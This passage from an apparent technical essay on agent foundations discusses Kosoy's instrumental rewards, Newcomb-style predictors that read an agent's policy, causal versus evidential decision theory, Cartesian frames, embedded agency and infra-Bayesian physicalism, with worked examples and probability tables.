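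Kosoy also speculates that people who die for others rely on their society as such an advisor. This could explain sacrifices by individuals but not a sacrifice by humanity as a whole, which has no advisor outside itself.

### Rewards that also depend on the history

A more general kind of reward, which Kosoy calls *semi-instrumental*, depends on the agent's history as well as on the instrumental state. The agent can still measure it, but only if it remembers the history. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for keeping a promise to restore a room to its original arrangement. The reward depends on how the room used to look, so an agent that has forgotten this cannot tell whether the promise has been kept, even after inspecting the room thoroughly.

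For any policy, there is a semi-instrumental reward that makes it optimal under every prior, much like the reward function for the diamond grid in the previous section. Knowing only that an agent maximises some semi-instrumental reward therefore doesn't help predict its behaviour. Kosoy argues that rewards on the instrumental state alone are a better model of goal-directed behaviour, because they depend on the state of the environment and not on how the agent reached it. But these rewards also need a further restriction to constrain behaviour, since a constant reward is continuous and affine and makes every policy optimal.

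### Undetectable differences

Kosoy's restriction has two advantages for a designer. In the example of the sealed box holding either a diamond or a piece of glass, the agent's utility depended on which programming language set its prior. The two models are the same instrumental state, so Kosoy's reward gives them the same value and removes this dependence. The restriction also excludes T₊ and T₋, which no learner can handle.

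The opposing intuition is that people care about things they will never know. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone hoping that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily. This hope is compatible with Kosoy's restriction, because finding the person would show whether it is true, and the restriction only requires that such an experiment exist. A harder case is a ship whose passengers have travelled beyond the reach of any signal. At launch, a reward could depend on whether an inspection would find the ship sound. But the reward couldn't distinguish two theories that agree on everything observable and differ about whether the passengers are alive a year later. Most people would say that this difference matters.

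The example of T₊ and T₋ shows that no agent can *learn* to satisfy such a preference, but the preference can still determine which policy is best. An agent that is 90% sure of T₊ does best by always taking a₊, with an expected reward of 0.9 per step after the first.

Expected-utility theory also doesn't by itself require rewards to be affine on instrumental states. It requires a lottery to be worth the average of its outcomes, but a child who counts "my parents agree" as an outcome can consistently value the two lotteries at the centre of the square differently. Kosoy has to assume further that undetectable differences shouldn't count. That assumption is reasonable for a designer whose agent has to improve with experience, but it seems too narrow as an account of what is worth wanting. The bodyguard example shows that even a designer may want to relax it.

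What an agent can detect also depends on its sensors. Two agents with different sensors have different spaces of instrumental states, so one can't simply adopt the other's reward. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy similarly objects that translating utilities into observations makes it impossible to say that agents with different observations have aligned preferences.

The same article returns to rewards on hidden states, partly because instrumental rewards are hard to specify. A designer usually starts with a particular model and a list of its good states. This list may violate the affine condition, like the reward for parents who agree. Even if it doesn't, there are usually many ways to extend it to all other environments. In 2019 Kosoy suggested choosing the extension whose experiment and scoring rule have the shortest program.

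In the 2023 proposal, the designer writes a partial model that assigns rewards to states but leaves many probabilities unspecified. Each of the agent's hypotheses fills in the details and maps its states to the designer's, so the agent always knows which reward applies. These hidden rewards can be unlearnable for the same reason as before, and Kosoy asks which of them coincide with semi-instrumental rewards.

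The partial model may also restrict what the agent can expect to see, and there is no reason to expect the world to satisfy a restriction that comes only from how the designer stated the goal. Kosoy therefore looks for partial models that allow every observable environment. A partial model whose states are the instrumental states meets this condition, and a note added to the article reports a way to construct many others, including finite ones.

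In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel change the agent's hypotheses to be about computations and physical states together. They also define which computations the physical universe carries out, so a goal can refer to those computations whether or not the agent ever observes their results.

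## A predictor that reads the agent's policy

Kosoy's rewards, like nearly everything before them, assume that an environment responds to the agent's actions and not to the policy that selects them. *Newcomb's problem*, named after the physicist William Newcomb, breaks this assumption. An agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

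Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are. Yet agents that take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, while those that take both usually leave with $1,000. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but the important point for comparing environments is that the box's contents depend on the agent's policy.

### Where the factorisation fails

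Suppose the predictor has a copy of the agent's policy and runs it once. If the copy takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box. The agent then chooses, using a fresh random draw, and sees whether the box is full. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the copy and the agent each do so independently with that probability, so the history "one box, full" has probability p².

We can compare this policy reader with two ordinary environments. One tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. The other, an action reader, watches the agent choose, then fills the box if the agent takes only that box.

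| History | Policy reader | Fair coin | Action reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box, full | p² | p/2 | p |
| one box, empty | p(1 − p) | p/2 | 0 |
| both boxes, full | p(1 − p) | (1 − p)/2 | 0 |
| both boxes, empty | (1 − p)² | (1 − p)/2 | 1 − p |

The first section gave two shortcuts for checking equality under every policy, and both fail here. The first was to test only fixed action sequences, here the policies p = 0 and p = 1. The policy reader and the action reader agree on both, but at every p in between, only the policy reader sometimes leaves the box empty for an agent that takes one box. The second was to test a single policy that gives every action a positive probability. The policy p = 1/2 does this, and the policy reader and the fair coin agree on it, but they differ at every other p.

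The probability of a history is still the policy's factor times the environment's factor. But the environment's factor now also contains p, so dividing out the policy's factor leaves a quantity that holds only for that policy.

Combining the short cuts by testing p = 0, 1/2 and 1 still isn't enough. A predictor that runs its copy three times and goes with the majority fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³. It agrees with the original policy reader at all three values, but at p = 0.8 it fills the box with probability 0.896 instead of 0.8. If we know that a predictor runs its copy at most n times and uses nothing else, the probability that it fills the box is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so testing n + 1 different values of p is enough. Without a limit on the number of runs, no finite number of tests is enough.

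The mistake can cost an agent $999,000. An agent with p = 1/2 expects $500,500 from both the policy reader and the fair coin. The best policy against the coin is to take both boxes, which earns $501,000 on average. Against the policy reader, that policy earns only $1,000, while always taking one box earns $1,000,000.

The definition of equality under every policy still applies when the predictor reads the agent's policy. Two environments are equal if, under each policy, every history has the same probability in both. Every policy then has the same expected utility in both, because the argument for this does not depend on the factorisation.

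### Predictors that are ordinary environments

A predictor that reads only past actions causes no difficulty, because its response depends only on the history and so the factorisation holds. Suppose the game runs for many rounds, and the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. Taking one box costs $1,000 now and brings in $1,000,000 next round, so an ordinary planner with a discount factor above 0.001 takes one box in every round but the last.

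A predictor that acts before the agent can still have the same statistics as an ordinary environment. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. An ordinary MDP can represent this. If the accuracy is 99%, the box is full with probability 0.99 after the agent takes one box and 0.01 after it takes both.

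The results p² and p therefore differ only because the predictor's copy and the agent use different random numbers. If they used the same ones, they would always choose alike, and the policy reader would have the same statistics as the action reader. Bell and colleagues consider the policy reader more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly. Someone with the source code could still work out the probabilities of their actions.

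An environment can also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In an example from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment simulates the agent on an altered history in which every reward was 0. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent's latest action matches the simulated one, and −1 otherwise. Suppose two agents both press A, receive 1, and press A again. The first would have pressed A whatever its reward, so it receives 1, while the second would have pressed B after a reward of 0, so it receives −1. Because their histories and latest actions were identical, a deterministic ordinary environment would have given them the same reward.

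### Adding the policy to the environment's inputs

The most direct fix is to let the environment's response depend explicitly on the policy. In Bell and colleagues' *Newcomblike decision processes*, the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend on the state, the action and the policy. An MDP is the special case in which they depend only on the state and the action.

One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose engineers run a trial in which the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they behave the same way either way, and careful driving does better. But if the car always drives carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of it, and its journeys will take longer than the trial suggested. The trial measured only how other drivers respond to the mixed policy of choosing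 a style at random.

Common learning algorithms can make the same mistake. They estimate the value of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 when full and the transparent one is worth 5. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque box, so a learner that converges ends up always taking both. It then earns 5 per round, although always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

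More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the final policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the agent takes has the highest value given that it follows that policy. A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment's response changes continuously with the policy, but it need not be the best policy, as Newcomb's problem shows.

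When a predictor reads the agent's policy, the best policy may be a random one. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city that a separate run of the agent's policy selects. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it chooses Damascus with probability p, it expects 20p(1 − p), so the best policy is to choose each city half the time. In an MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal, but here both deterministic policies earn 0. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't converge to an even mixture, so it can't converge at all.

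Softmax learners, whose action probabilities rise smoothly with the estimates, did better in simulations. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, they reliably found the best policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough. That policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions on which these learners almost surely never settle on a policy.

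If the predictor's response is discontinuous, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor fills the box whenever p is above 1/2. The agent's expected payoff then rises toward $1,000,500 as p falls toward 1/2, but never reaches it.

### Causal and evidential choice

Another approach keeps a fixed probability model and changes how the agent uses it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the world a hidden state s that can influence both the agent's actions and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, s is "full" or "empty", each with probability 1/2. For a predictor with a 1% error rate, the model assigns probability 0.99 to the agent taking one box if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty.

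*Evidential decision theory* treats the action as evidence about the hidden state, so it uses P(s | a). *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what would happen if something outside the model set it. Since the action doesn't cause the hidden state, the causal rule uses P(s).

| Rule | P(full), taking one box | P(full), taking both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
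| Evidential | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Each rule turns the model into an ordinary environment. The evidential rule produces an action reader that errs 1% of the time, and the causal rule produces the fair coin. Neither produces the policy reader, whose chance of filling the box varies with p. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) similarly objects that both theories misrepresent the causal structure of the problem.

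Neither the evidential agent nor the causal agent does better in every problem. Everitt and colleagues also consider a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so the evidential agent refuses. The causal agent pets the kitten and is better off.

When an agent acts over several steps, the evidential rule has two versions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. An agent that uses its whole policy as evidence reasons that it wouldn't pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that uses only its next action sees the doctor. The causal rule has only one version, because it never treats the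 agent's future actions as evidence.

Everitt and colleagues then consider merging all the hidden states into one while preserving the probabilities of actions and observations. Both evidential rules make the same choices as before, because they use only those probabilities. But an action can't be evidence about the hidden state when there is only one, so the causal rule becomes identical to the evidential rule that uses the next action. In Newcomb's problem, merging "full" and "empty" makes the causal agent take one box. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

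### Environments as columns of a matrix

Whichever rule the agent uses, someone has to decide what counts as an option and what counts as an environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) studies this division without probabilities. A *Cartesian frame* is a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each possible environment, and the resulting outcome in each cell.

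Two columns count as the same environment if they have the same entry in every row, and duplicate rows count as the same option. Garrabrant and colleagues call two frames *biextensionally equivalent* if they match after all duplicates are merged, ignoring the names of rows and columns. This is much like equality under every policy, because two environments count as different only if they respond differently to something the agent can do.

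In one example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, while the highway is always worth 5. The three kinds of weather are different environments. If the seaside road closes, all three columns contain only a 5, so the frame has a single environment.

For Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant and colleagues use one column for a full box and another for an empty box. The columns could also represent whether the prediction is right.

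| The agent takes | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in every column if the columns of the payoff matrix are the possible contents of the boxes, but if the columns are whether the prediction is right or wrong, taking one box is better when the prediction is right. Both versions of the matrix contain the same four outcomes, so the outcomes alone don't determine which columns to use.

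A frame can also represent the policy reader exactly. Each row is a policy, each column is an environment, and each entry is the distribution over histories that the two produce. Two environments are equal under every policy exactly when their columns are identical. If the frame has rows only for p = 0 and p = 1, the policy reader and the action reader count as the same environment, just as closing the seaside road makes different weather count as the same.

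### What "every policy" means inside the world

All frames share the assumption that the agent can combine any of its options with any environment. This is the *Cartesian* assumption that the agent stands outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who influences the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

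A real agent is a computation that part of the world carries out. Its policy is therefore a fact about the world, and it isn't obvious what changing the policy would involve. Suppose the agent's program in Newcomb's problem originally takes one box with probability q. If we change the probability to p in both the agent and the predictor's copy, the history "one box, full" has probability p². If we change it only in the agent, that history has probability pq, because the predictor still fills the box with probability q, whatever p is.

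*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such problems as cases where the world contains "several approximately you-shaped pieces". It considers treating exact copies as entirely under the agent's control, but this doesn't cover a predictor that works from a rough sketch of the agent.

One response is to let the agent predict its own actions too. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call a probability distribution over whole sequences of actions and observations a *universe*. Their agent assigns weights to many universes and updates them on both its actions and its observations. To plan, it predicts what it would observe conditional on each action, which is the evidential rule for the next action. "Every policy" then means every policy that the agent can evaluate with these conditional predictions. The predictions are defined for all actions only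 if the agent gives every possible history positive probability, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*. The agent meets this condition if its universes include one in which everything is random.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two universes. In one, it takes one box with probability 0.99 and the box is full. In the other, it takes one box with probability 0.01 and the box is empty. Given that it takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99. If we split each universe into a policy and an environment and average only the environments, the probability falls to 0.5. So unlike AIXI, which can merge programs that respond alike, the agent can't merge universes just because their environments respond alike.

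An ordinary agent given a single environment containing the evidential predictions would plan in the same way as the original agent. But Meulemans and colleagues note that it would be certain of its environment, whereas the original is uncertain which universe it is in. An agent that explores by Thompson sampling needs that uncertainty.

The agent described by Meulemans and colleagues makes predictions that converge to the truth if its prior gives the true universe positive weight. This condition is demanding because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior can change its behaviour and therefore the universe it has to learn. AIXI can't meet the condition, since no program in its class can compute AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult it, and also construct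 an alternative. Their agents can cooperate with exact copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because they treat their own choice as evidence about the copy's choice.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows what can go wrong without such a device. Its *joint AIXI* predicts actions and observations together, using the same kind of universal mixture over programs. In one environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Yet for some sequences of actions, the mixture's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence. If the mixture is rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1, it learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions.

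### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism goes further and drops the boundary between agent and environment. Its hypotheses cover computations and physical states together. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave some probabilities completely unspecified. The agent locates itself in the universe by working out where its source code runs and on what inputs. A predictor that simulates the agent therefore counts as another place where that code runs.

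If a program's output is certain, as with 2 + 2, there is no meaningful difference between a universe that runs the program and one that doesn't. Likewise, an agent can consider different policies only if its hypotheses leave its own behaviour open. If a hypothesis were a single probability distribution, most policies would contradict it. "Every policy" therefore means every way of filling in what the hypothesis leaves open about the agent's program.

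Under the theory, two physical descriptions are interchangeable if they support the same beliefs about computations, even if they use entirely different variables. This is because the agent's preferences don't depend directly on the physical state.

This standard restricts what the agent can want. By the theory's *monotonicity principle*, running more computations can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It must rate a universe where it sees both at least as highly as one where it sees only red, and that one at least as highly as one where it sees neither. For a selfish agent, no experience could then be worse than death. Many people would disagree, and Kosoy regards this conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. The original formulation also covers only finite sets of physical states and has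 no proven regret bounds.

### Bisimulation, but of which states?

Bisimulation compares states one step at a time. Whether this avoids the question of what "every policy" means depends on which states one compares. The argument below follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

If the states belong to the environment alone, with actions as inputs, the definition doesn't apply to the policy reader. The definition requires a fixed probability κ(o, C | s, a) of each output and next group, but the policy reader's probability of filling the box changes with p.

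If the states are states of the whole universe, including the agent, actions become outputs and the definition applies again. But it then compares universes that each contain a particular program. If that program takes one box with probability 1/2, a universe where the predictor runs a copy of it is bisimilar to one where the predictor tosses a fair coin, because in both the box is full half the time and the agent then chooses each option half the time. If we replace the program and any copy of it with one that always takes one box, the box is always full in the first universe but still full only half the time in the second. Bisimulation missed this difference for the same reason that testing a single mixed policy did.

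This kind of bisimulation is enough for an agent that follows Everitt and colleagues' causal rule or their evidential rule for the next action. Bisimilar states give the same joint probabilities for the next action and observation. Since the model gives every action positive probability, these states also give the same probabilities for what follows each action, so each rule assigns them the same values. Merging "full" and "empty" changed the causal agent's choice, but those states are not bisimilar, because the agent takes one box with probability 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other.

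If an agent chooses its own program, the comparison must also cover the other programs it could choose. We can treat the program p as an input that the universe receives at the start. The policy reader then becomes an ordinary environment whose first "action" is the choice of p, and both standards apply again.

The two criteria also differ here as they do in the guessing game. Suppose one predictor runs its copy before the agent chooses, and another runs it after the choice, just before the agent opens the box. Both give "one box, full" a probability of p² for every p, so they are equal under every policy, but they are not bisimilar because chance settles the contents at different times. An agent that chooses p and cares only about the history can treat the two predictors as the same. But to verify that they are the same, it has to compare them for every p. Bisimulation does not avoid this,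 because each choice of program leads to its own states.
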